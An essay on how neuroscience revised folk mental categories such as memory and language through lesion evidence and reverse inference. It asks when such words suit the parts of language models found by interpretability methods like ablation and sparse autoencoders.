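# How neuroscience revised its mental categories, and what that means for the vocabulary of machine learning

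## What a cognitive ontology is

A cognitive ontology is an account of which mental capacities, states and processes exist and how they relate to one another. Every theory of the mind contains one, even if its authors never set it out. For example, if one psychologist thinks people read a printed word by one of two processes, recognising it whole or sounding it out, and another thinks they use a single process, their theories contain different ontologies.

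Psychology took much of its ontology from everyday speech. People talked about memory, attention and emotion long before anyone could record brain activity. In 1890 William James used these three categories, along with imagination and reasoning, to organise the study of the mind, and researchers still divide up their work in broadly the same way. Since the early 2000s, brain imaging has given neuroscientists reasons to doubt that all of these folk categories correspond to real divisions in the brain. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI language models have begun to use many of the same words to describe what they find.

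### Three senses of the term

Writers on the subject use "ontology" in different senses. *What Is a Cognitive Ontology, Anyway?* (Janssen, Klein and Slors, 2017), the introduction to a journal issue on the debate, discusses this problem. Philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly mean a claim about what exists. The two-route theory of reading is one such claim, and evidence can count against it.

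Data scientists use "ontology" to mean a standard terminology. Some laboratories call a certain patch of the visual cortex V5 and others call it MT, so a search for one name misses the results filed under the other. A shared dictionary fixes this without settling what the patch does. The Cognitive Atlas is an attempt at such a dictionary for mental terms. Philosophers also use the word for a view about which types of entity a theory of the mind may contain. Someone who expects innate modules and someone who expects learned associations can draw up quite different lists of these entities from the same experiments.

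The senses of "cognitive ontology" are easy to confuse. A committee can agree on a definition of "attention" without settling whether anything in the brain corresponds to it. To avoid this confusion, Khalidi's *Cognitive Ontology* (2023) distinguishes kinds, which are groupings in the world, from categories, which are the concepts people have of them. The dispute in neuroscience is over whether psychology's categories correspond to kinds.

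### Churchland's case against everyday psychology

The most sweeping doubt came from the philosopher Paul Churchland. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that everyday psychology, which he called folk psychology, is an empirical theory and probably a false one. It has laws, though people don't usually write them down. For example, anyone who fears that p wants p not to be the case, and anyone who hopes that p and then discovers that p is pleased that p. Churchland argued that these laws have the same form as the laws of physics, such as the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, except that they relate propositions instead of numbers. Like any empirical theory, folk psychology could turn out to be wrong, in which case the mental states it describes, such as fear and hope, may not exist.

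Churchland had three complaints about the theory. It leaves a great deal unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence and the ability to catch a ball on the run. It does especially badly with learning, which it treats as storing and handling beliefs, even though infants must first learn how to do that. It has also made little progress, since people today explain one another's behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Finally, it is isolated from the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no visible place. Churchland compared the theory to alchemy at the time when chemistry was taking shape.

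The standard reply came from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of its material. On this view no discovery about neurons could displace belief or desire, because those words never described neurons. Churchland answered that alchemists could have defended their theory against the new chemistry in the same way. They held that a spirit called mercury gave metals their character. They could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a disposition to shine, to melt under heat and to combine with other matter in the same state, then claimed that chemistry could not displace alchemy because alchemy described a more abstract level of nature. Churchland's objection was that this defence would save any theory. He granted that the correct account of the mind might well be functional, but denied that the functions named by folk psychology had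 any special claim to be part of it. His answer also applies to machines, because people usually rely on a functional definition to justify using a mental word for something without neurons.

Despite his strong rhetoric, he concluded that the facts so far required only that people take the possibility of elimination seriously. His argument also treats folk psychology as a whole. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep is no reason to doubt the concept of memory in particular, and it does not suggest what concept should replace memory. He was also mainly concerned with beliefs and desires. Dražil (2022), in *Lidová psychologie v současné neurovědě* ("Folk psychology in contemporary neuroscience"), observes that this dispute took place almost entirely among philosophers, and that the later debate covers every lay term used in brain research, from memory to love. He prefers a weaker lesson,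 which he takes from the philosopher Dominic Murphy, that neuroscience need not replace folk psychology but is not bound by it either.

### One region, many tasks

The doubt became practical in 2005, when the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out that tasks psychologists treat as distinct often activate the same parts of the brain. Their main example, which Klein (2012) describes in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, was the left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, a strip of cortex on the underside of the brain. In 2000 Laurent Cohen and colleagues reported that the region responds more when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, and concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words. But it is also more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects, and when they decide what action goes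 with an object rather than how big it is. It responds when they name patches of colour, and even when they read Braille, which involves no visual word forms.

Dražil recounts that three lines of research had by then given the region three different labels. One team described it as an area for the visual form of words, another as an area sensitive to the visual attributes of animals, and a third as an area for recognising things by touch and sight. Each label reflected the comparison that the team happened to run.

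Just as one region can take part in many functions, several different structures can each carry out the same function. *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints* (Viola, 2017) calls such a region pluripotent and such a function degenerate, a term that doesn't imply decay here. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses degeneracy to explain why two injuries together can impair an ability by more than the sum of their separate effects. If either of two structures can support an ability, the ability largely survives until both are damaged. Pluripotency and degeneracy together make the mapping between mental functions and parts of the brain many-to-many.

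According to Viola, most cognitive neuroscientists assume that the mind divides into distinct entities, that the brain does too, and that the two correspond in some systematic way. Researchers in the early imaging studies also expected this correspondence to be one to one. When a one-to-one correspondence fails to appear, imaging results alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the list of mental functions, the way anatomists have divided the brain, or the expectation itself.

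Price and Friston mainly blamed the list of mental functions. They wanted an ontology that would let researchers predict function from structure and structure from function, and thought more abstract labels would provide it. For the fusiform region they proposed "sensorimotor integration", which is true of every task that activates it. Klein grants that this strategy can work. Many programs use the fast Fourier transform. It helps to compress pictures in one program and to separate audio channels in another, but in both it converts a signal into its component frequencies, and that general description is informative.

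Klein objects that some parts have no informative general description. The pistons of a diesel truck with an engine brake sometimes drive the truck and sometimes slow it down. A description that covers both cases, such as "they speed the truck up, slow it down or keep it steady", is true of everything under the hood. He thinks "sensorimotor integration" is similarly uninformative, because nearly all of the cortex does it and no theory of reading could conflict with it. The objection is strong, since a label general enough to fit every observation rules nothing out. Klein proposes giving a region a function only relative to the network of other regions active at the time.

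Dražil reports a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack that gives another reason to be wary of a good match between a mental word and a brain region. Poldrack imagined nineteenth-century phrenologists with modern scanners. Phrenologists believed that the brain contained an organ for each of a list of mental faculties, and few scientists would defend that list today. Poldrack reckoned that they would almost certainly have found regions that respond whenever a given faculty is at work. Reliable activation is therefore poor evidence that a category is sound, because a partly wrong list can overlap with the brain's real divisions well enough to produce reliable results.

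### What can happen to a category

Other sciences have revised their categories many times. In *Intertheoretic Reduction*, Paul and Patricia Churchland arrange the historical cases along a spectrum, from categories that survive under a new description to categories that disappear. Most of the cases in the table come from their paper.

| Outcome | Case |
|---|---|
| Keep | The temperature of a gas turned out to be the average kinetic energy of its molecules. The old word and the old gas law remained in use. |
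| Split | In everyday talk both a log and the sun burn. The log combines with oxygen, while the sun fuses atomic nuclei. |
| Merge | Light and radiant heat turned out to be electromagnetic waves of different lengths. |
| Redefine | For Newton, mass belonged to a body by itself. In special relativity it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. |
| Retire | Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier argued that they take up oxygen, and phlogiston dropped out of chemistry. |

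Nobody could have predicted these outcomes. The split between the two sorts of burning began when physicists calculated that chemical or mechanical energy could keep a star shining for a few tens of millions of years at most. Geologists, however, had evidence that the Earth was billions of years old. Lord Kelvin was ready to conclude that the stars were young. The discovery of nuclear energy resolved the conflict and removed any reason to treat the sun as a large fire.

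A category can also survive without any reduction. Physicists spent decades trying to explain electromagnetism as the mechanics of an invisible medium, the aether. They failed, and the theory of electromagnetism is now accepted without a mechanical explanation. Failing to find a mechanism under a category is therefore weak grounds for dropping it, although Churchland and Churchland also point out that the failure sometimes means the old theory was radically false.

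### The parts of a language model

The same outcomes are possible for mental words applied to AI, but the parts and the tools are different. A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. Inside a layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, so the numbers for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. Engineers use "attention" here for a weighted average, and whether the operation has much in common with human attention is an open question. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

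The network's activations are the numbers that pass through it at a given moment, and each number is the response of one unit, or "neuron". Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how the model produces its output, have to decide which parts to study, and the obvious choices work poorly. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations may extend across more than one layer. The many-to-many mapping therefore appears here too.

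A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the meaningful parts of a model are features, which are directions in its activations, and that a model can have more features than units. For example, the activations of two units form a point on a plane, which has room for two features at right angles. Three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, the reading along each of the others is minus one half, and a rule that ignores negative readings removes this interference. If two are active at once, both read at half strength, so the arrangement works only when each feature is rarely active. Sharkey and colleagues caution that superposition may be no more than a useful picture, and that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

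Researchers have four main tools for relating such parts to functions. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations on true and false sentences, then fit a rule that separates the two groups. If the rule works on new sentences, the activations carry information about truth. A probe detects only correlations, so it can't show whether the model uses that information.

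A sparse autoencoder requires no list of properties in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction and each f is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. The researcher then reads the texts in which a given strength is high and gives the direction a name. The rewriting loses a good deal. When researchers put an autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

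The remaining tools interfere with the model. In ablation, a researcher switches off or replaces a part to see what changes, much as a neurologist learns from a patient's injury. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Both give evidence about causes, unlike probes and autoencoders used by themselves.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between work that starts from a model's parts and looks for their roles, and work that starts from a role and looks for the parts that play it. A probe for truth is the second kind, because the researcher chose truth in advance. An autoencoder starts from the parts, but a person still names what it finds. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's research on the internal workings of its models on these grounds, arguing that the explanations rest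 on categories, relationships and labels that the investigators brought with them.

### When a mental word earns its place

Machine learning researchers already borrow heavily from the vocabulary of psychology. A survey of interpretability methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), urges them to draw explicit parallels between the mechanisms they find in models and the human systems for attention, memory, language and executive control. It describes those systems as established, which is too strong, because neuroscientists have been arguing over the categories for two decades. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for psychological constructs inside models to explain how they predict emotions. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also borrows methods from neuroscience, dividing models into functional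 regions and drawing up cognitive atlases of them. It sensibly avoids assuming that models and brains share mechanisms, but that leaves open whether the categories in the atlas are right for either system.

Khalidi points out that nobody can tell whether a category is right by comparing it directly with the world, because people understand the world through their categories. They can only see how well a category lets them generalise, explain and predict. He adds that a psychological category may pass this test without matching any structure in the brain. Burnston (2021), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives mental categories a smaller role, as guides for finding differences in behaviour that may be relevant to the brain. In his view, the explanation comes from the information processing itself.

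On either view, "memory" could be a good word for something a model does without being a good word for any of its parts. Calling a feature or a group of attention heads a memory system is a further claim, and it should add something to a record of when those parts are active. It might help researchers predict what else the parts will respond to, or which abilities the model will lose and which it will keep if they are removed. For each kind of evidence, the question is therefore when a mental word adds something to the description of a mechanism.

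## Evidence from damage: how memory was divided

If two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, an injury can take away one and leave the other. Neurologists were already using such cases in the 1860s, when Paul Broca described patients who had lost the ability to speak. In the second half of the twentieth century, the same kind of evidence led researchers to divide memory into several systems.

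Before the case of patient H.M., few researchers expected memory to depend on a specific part of the brain. The psychologist Karl Lashley had reported that rats had trouble with a complex maze after damage to any part of the cortex, if the damage covered more than 15 per cent of it. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, writes that Lashley's influence led researchers to see memory as spread across the cortex and integrated with perception and intelligence.

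### Patient H.M.

On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old man, H.M., whose epileptic seizures had left him unable to work. Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, reaching back about 8 centimetres by his estimate. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) thought the operation had probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe, along with the amygdala and some of the neighbouring cortex.

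The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. At home he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he couldn't remember eating. When Milner tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He scored 67 on a memory scale that, like IQ, has an average of about 100. Yet his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, and Milner found no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. He had lost some memories from the three years before the operation, but his memories of early life seemed normal.

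One patient could not show which part of the missing tissue mattered, so Scoville and Milner examined nine others who had undergone temporal lobe surgery, most for psychotic illness. They obtained both scores for seven of the ten patients.

| Patient | Extent of removal | IQ | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 8 cm, both sides | 112 | 67 |
| M.B. | 8 cm, both sides | 78 | 60 |
| D.C. | 5.5 cm, both sides | 122 | 70 |
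| M.R. | 5 cm, both sides | 123 | 81 |
| A.Z. | 5 cm, both sides | 96 | 84 |
| I.S. | 4 cm, both sides, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | 9 cm, right side only | 93 | 90 |

The most informative comparison is I.S., who had lost the amygdala on both sides but kept the hippocampus, and whose memory was excellent. D.C. fits less well, because his removal was smaller than H.M.'s but his memory was just as bad. Scoville and Milner concluded that the hippocampus and the adjoining gyrus, separately or together, were critical for retaining new experience.

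Later writers often attributed H.M.'s amnesia to hippocampal damage alone, a claim Milner said she had never made. According to Squire, the amnesia was so severe because H.M. had also lost neighbouring cortex, and damage confined to the hippocampus impairs memory considerably less. Brain scans in the 1990s showed that the lesion extended only a little more than 5 centimetres, which meant that researchers had been drawing conclusions from a wrong estimate of its size for four decades.

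### From one memory to several

Some of H.M.'s memory for new material survived. He could repeat six digits, and by rehearsing constantly he once remembered a three-digit number for 15 minutes. As soon as his attention moved elsewhere, he forgot the whole episode. He forgot faces and abstract designs, which are hard to rehearse, in under a minute. This fitted William James's 1890 distinction between what is still in mind and what a person has to bring back.

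Milner reported a more surprising result in 1962. She had asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star with a pencil while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. He improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days. At the end he did not remember doing the task before.

For a time researchers treated motor skill as an exception. Then in 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients could also learn a perceptual skill, reading mirror-reversed text. They proposed dividing memory into declarative memory (conscious knowledge of facts and events) and procedural memory (skills). As researchers found more kinds of learning that survived amnesia, they replaced "procedural" with the broader term "nondeclarative". It covers skills, habits, simple conditioning, emotional learning and priming, in which a recent encounter with something makes it easier to process.

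Researchers split the folk category of memory in two, but the halves are not equally good categories. Declarative memory has a characteristic pattern of loss and depends on an identifiable set of brain structures. Nondeclarative memory covers everything else, including kinds of memory that depend variously on the basal ganglia, the cerebellum, the amygdala and the neocortex. These mainly have in common that they survive damage like H.M.'s, so "nondeclarative" is a useful heading but is unlikely to pick out a single mechanism.

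The amnesia also proved hard to reproduce in animals. Scoville performed the same operation on monkeys, and they seemed able to learn tasks that H.M. could not. Researchers later worked out that monkeys and humans were using different kinds of memory for some of these tasks. A monkey learns to tell two objects apart as a habit, over hundreds of trials, using the basal ganglia.

The idea that there are several kinds of memory is older than the evidence from lesions. Cassel, Cassel and Manning (2012), in *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, find one version in Augustine's *Confessions*, written around the year 400, and another in an 1803 book by the French philosopher Maine de Biran. Both men relied on introspection. Maine de Biran separated a "mechanical" memory for sequences of movements or words from a "representative" memory for events and images that people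 consciously recall. Researchers later used lesions to choose between possible divisions, but they still disagree about whether to divide memory into conscious and unconscious kinds.

*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror-drawing task, and used them while he drew. His improvement shows that practice can have lasting effects on someone who remembers none of it, but not that a skill can operate without factual knowledge.

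### What a dissociation can show

H.M. alone provides a single dissociation, since he lost one ability and kept another. But the lost task may simply have been harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

The standard model of the 1960s offered a rival explanation of H.M.'s memory loss. In this model, information passed through a short-term store on its way to long-term memory, and H.M.'s operation had damaged only the later stage. The model implied that nobody could have a bad short-term memory and a normal long-term one. When Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice that she might have found such a patient, he replied that this was "theoretically impossible". The patient, K.F., had an injury to the left parietal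 lobe. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned pairs of words normally. H.M. and K.F. together form a double dissociation, and their cases persuaded many researchers that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

Even a double dissociation can mislead if researchers define it loosely. Suppose a single system performs two tasks. Patient A, with light damage, scores 95 on the first task and 70 on the second. Patient B, with heavy damage, scores 10 and 30. This looks like a double dissociation because each patient does better on a different task, but both tasks depend on the same system. Performance on the first task barely drops with light damage and then collapses with heavy damage, while performance on the second declines steadily.

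Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. Suppose both tasks depend on a single system. Let r be the amount of it that survives, and let f(r) and g(r) be the scores on the two tasks, neither of which falls as r rises. If A beats B on the first task, then f(r_A) > f(r_B), so A must have more of the system left. Then g(r_A) is at least as large as g(r_B), and B can't beat A on the second task. If B does beat A, damage to a single system can't explain the results. H.M. and K.F. show this pattern. H.M. was far better at repeating digits, and K.F. was far better at learning word pairs. H.M. scored zero on the hardest pairs.

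Still, two patients can each do better on the task the other finds harder without having damage to two separate modules, meaning components that work and fail more or less independently. Both tasks might use the same two components, with each task relying more heavily on a different one. There may also be no separate components. For example, one person can have a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another at 15 degrees, although the cells responsible belong to one continuous map.

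In 1995 David Plaut demonstrated this possibility with a small artificial network that had learned to read 40 words. When he cut connections early in the network, it lost mainly abstract words. When he cut connections to a group of units that refined the word's meaning, it lost mainly concrete ones. Two patients show the same contrast. One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while the other read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. Yet Plaut had not built a module for either type of word. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two sites did contribute differently to the two types, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a module.

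Bullinaria also warns that small networks can produce spurious double dissociations, because removing a single unit can shift the result in either direction. The effect disappeared in his larger simulated networks, but avoiding it could take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task required. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, explain the apparent dissociations in their own network as the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network enough times, or see enough patients, some cases will show a striking pattern by chance.

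Davies answers that evidence never strictly proves a theory in any science, and that neuropsychologists never needed such proof. A double dissociation favours whichever theory explains it best. On this view, K.F. was important because the leading theory of the day implied that a patient with his pattern of impairment could not exist.

### The border with language

Squire concluded from H.M.'s case that memory is separable from other cognitive abilities. Language seemed to be one of those abilities, since amnesic patients can hold a conversation. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) describes two studies that make the distinction between language and memory less clear.

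In the first, Caitlin Hilverman and Melissa Duff asked three people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain to name pictures. All three had had profound amnesia for more than 17 years, and standard tests had found no language disorder. Compared with ten matched healthy people, they named fewer pictures correctly, said "I don't know" more often and were less accurate with less familiar words. The second study was a meta-analysis of memory in people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that begins with the loss of language. They did worse than healthy people on tests of episodic memory, the memory for particular events, whether the tests used words or pictures.

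These are associations, which are weaker evidence than dissociations. Two separate systems can fail together because they lie close to each other in the brain. There were also only three patients, and two had suffered a lack of oxygen, which can harm tissue well beyond the hippocampus. Piai and colleagues conclude only that retrieving words and retrieving episodes are related in some way. The evidence doesn't show whether language depends on memory, is a kind of memory or only shares some mechanisms with it. When they polled the audience at a neuropsychology workshop, most of those who answered did not consider joint impairment a good criterion for treating two abilities as one domain.

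### Lesions on a known machine

Nobody can check conclusions about a brain against a known right answer, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

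Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might label some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". The label would be wrong, because no transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each one helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which one game happens to use when the others don't. The finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

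The lesions were perfect, far cleaner than any surgery, so the mistake lay in the list of functions. Jonas and Kording had sorted the chip's behaviour into games, but the chip's parts are not divided by game. They suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Neuroscientists rarely have that option, since even a simple laboratory task involves perception, attention and movement. One can object that a single transistor is a poor stand-in for a brain region. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, but they don't think that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

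### What "memory" means in a language model

Engineers use the word "memory" for several things in language models. One is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it processes any input. The weights hold facts such as the capital of France. Another is the context, the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far. Many systems also have an external store, such as a file of notes or a database, from which a program copies passages into the context.

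A language model's weights, context and external notes are separate by design. Clearing the context or deleting the notes leaves the weights unchanged. A chatbot with no external store resembles H.M. in some ways. It can use what is in front of it and what it learned long ago, but it retains nothing from a conversation once the context is gone. H.M. went on acquiring skills, however, whereas a model with fixed weights acquires neither skills nor facts.

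Squire's division does not match any of these boundaries. The same training gives the weights both facts, which sound declarative, and the ability to produce a grammatical sentence, which sounds more like a skill. Ablation could test whether the two depend on different parts of the network. Studies from 2022, cited in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), pointed toward a separation by linking particular neurons to the retrieval of facts. The 2026 paper itself looks for separate neurons for language and for several kinds of reasoning, but does not include memory as a category.

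### The search for language units

In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to find the units in language models that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. When they set those units to zero, performance on language tasks fell, and they concluded that the units formed a language network.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models? (2025)* disputes that inference. Setting a unit to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which may impair the model regardless of what the unit does. The procedure might also have selected a few outlier neurons on which the whole model depends.

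Removing an equal number of random units is a partial check. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models (2025)* reports this comparison on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Ablating the 0.5 per cent of units that responded most to syntax had an average effect of 5.34 per cent, against 0.97 per cent for random units. When 5 per cent of units were ablated, the effects were 15.17 per cent and 12.72 per cent, so most of the damage from the larger lesion did not depend on which units were removed. Lashley's experiments on rats had raised the same problem, that a lesion can do harm by its size as well as its location.

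Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) had less success with other abilities in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They searched 11 language models and five models that also process images for units that served mathematics or theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. Strong activity was evidently a poor guide to what a unit contributed, since ablating weakly active units sometimes did more harm than ablating strongly active ones. The mathematics units also often mattered more for theory of mind than the theory-of-mind units did.

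Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect instead. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem came with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated a neuron's importance as

importance ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation on the original problem, a′ is its activation on the near-copy, and L is the model's preference for the original answer over the other one. The product approximates how much that preference would change if a′ replaced a. They then made the replacement for the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and tested the model on the other tasks.

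| Source of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results show several double dissociations, and the pattern held in all six models. The models made grammatical errors after the language ablations but mostly still reasoned correctly, while after the physical-reasoning ablations they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, which suggests that the finer pattern does not come merely from the vocabulary of the problems.

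Han and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that a mental category can predict what an ablation will do to a language model. Its weakness is the choice of tasks, a problem that Jonas and Kording exposed. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by their overlap in neurons, without using the domain labels, and largely recovered the four domains. But they had chosen the tasks to represent those domains. Tasks that mix the domains, or belong to none of them, might reveal different divisions.

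Ablation results also depend on the measure of importance used to select neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real? (2026)* reports ablations of neurons selective for Chinese or for English in 17 models. When neurons were selected by a measure similar to that of Han and colleagues, the Chinese ablations hurt Chinese more than English in every model, while the English results were less consistent. Selecting neurons by how strongly they fired changed these results. The only conclusion that held under both measures was that most models contain some language-specific structure. Which language that structure served, and how cleanly, varied with the measure.

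### When other parts take over

An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Wilder Penfield and Milner had studied more than 90 patients after surgery on one temporal lobe, and nearly all of them kept their general memory because the remaining hippocampus was enough. Taken alone, those cases would wrongly suggest that memory does not need the hippocampus. Two other patients became severely amnesic after the same kind of operation. Penfield and Milner guessed that each already had undetected damage on the opposite side, and an autopsy later confirmed this for one of them.

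Brains can also reorganise after an injury, and patients learn new ways to do old tasks. Davies notes that neuropsychologists have to assume damage removes components without adding new ones. A workaround that uses only the surviving components is consistent with that assumption, but it can still let a patient score normally on a test of the lost ability.

A model with fixed weights cannot relearn during a test, but ablating one part changes the input to every later layer, and parts that had contributed little may then contribute more. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that copied a name from earlier in a sentence. When they ablated those heads, other heads took over much of the copying. Anyone who looked only at the output could have concluded that the original heads hardly mattered.

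Researchers can reduce this risk by ablating likely substitutes together. They can also disable everything except the proposed parts to see whether those are sufficient for the task, a test no surgeon could run on a patient. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* recommends looking for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that are necessary and sufficient for a task and contain nothing superfluous.

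## Evidence from activation: reverse inference and feature labels

Brain injuries are rare and seldom affect the area a researcher wants to study. Imaging avoids both problems, because healthy volunteers can do a task while a scanner records which parts of the brain become more active. If the task requires a certain mental process, the researcher learns which regions tend to be active during that process. Neuroscientists call this step from task to activity forward inference, although Henson (2006) uses the term for choosing between theories of the mind by the different patterns of activity they predict.

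In reverse inference, a researcher sees activity in a brain region that earlier studies linked to a mental process, and concludes that the process is taking place. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) gives an example from a study of rats. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards, was more active when mother rats suckled their pups than when the mothers received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

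This reasoning is invalid as a deduction, because the conclusion would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum. Poldrack found such reasoning in nearly every imaging paper, including his own. He did not want to ban it, since activation in the striatum is still some evidence of reward, but he wanted to know how much evidence it provides.

### Broca's area and language

Let M mean that the mental process is taking place and A that the region is active. The probability that both are true can be written in two ways:

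P(M and A) = P(M | A) × P(A) = P(A | M) × P(M)

Here P(M | A) is the probability of M given A. Dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

P(A) has two parts, because the region can be active with the process or without it:

P(A) = P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)

Forward inference supplies only P(A | M). A reverse inference also needs the false-positive rate, P(A | not M), and the prior, P(M), which is how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan.

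Poldrack estimated these numbers for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that neurologists have associated with language since the nineteenth century. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
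| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.46% |

Poldrack assumed a prior of 0.5, meaning that language was as likely as not to be involved. The probability of language given activity is then

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.0846 × 0.5) = 0.69

The Bayes factor, which measures how far the evidence shifts the odds, is 19.1 / 8.46, or about 2.3. If the odds that language is involved start out even, activity in Broca's area raises them to 2.3 to 1. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. This is one of the best-known links between a mental ability and a brain region, so the result is discouraging for the rest.

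A prior of 0.5 was also high for the database as a whole, in which only 27 per cent of the comparisons concerned language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the region, 166 (45 per cent) concerned language. The Bayes factor depended on the size of the region, rising to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and falling to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

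Bayes' rule can show how well activity predicts the database's labels, but not whether those labels are good ones. If volunteers silently named the pictures in a memory experiment, for example, some of the 199 "false positives" involved language after all. BrainMap's categories were also coarse, since it divided memory into explicit, implicit and working memory but treated attention as a single category. Poldrack concluded that strong reverse inferences would not be possible until a detailed cognitive ontology existed.

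### Neurosynth and the words authors use

BrainMap relied on people to read and code each article, and they could not keep up with the literature. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni and colleagues released Neurosynth, which automates the work. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that a program extracts the reported brain coordinates and frequently used words from each article. It then compares articles that use a given term with those that don't. By December 2022 the database contained 507,891 activations from 14,371 studies, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*.

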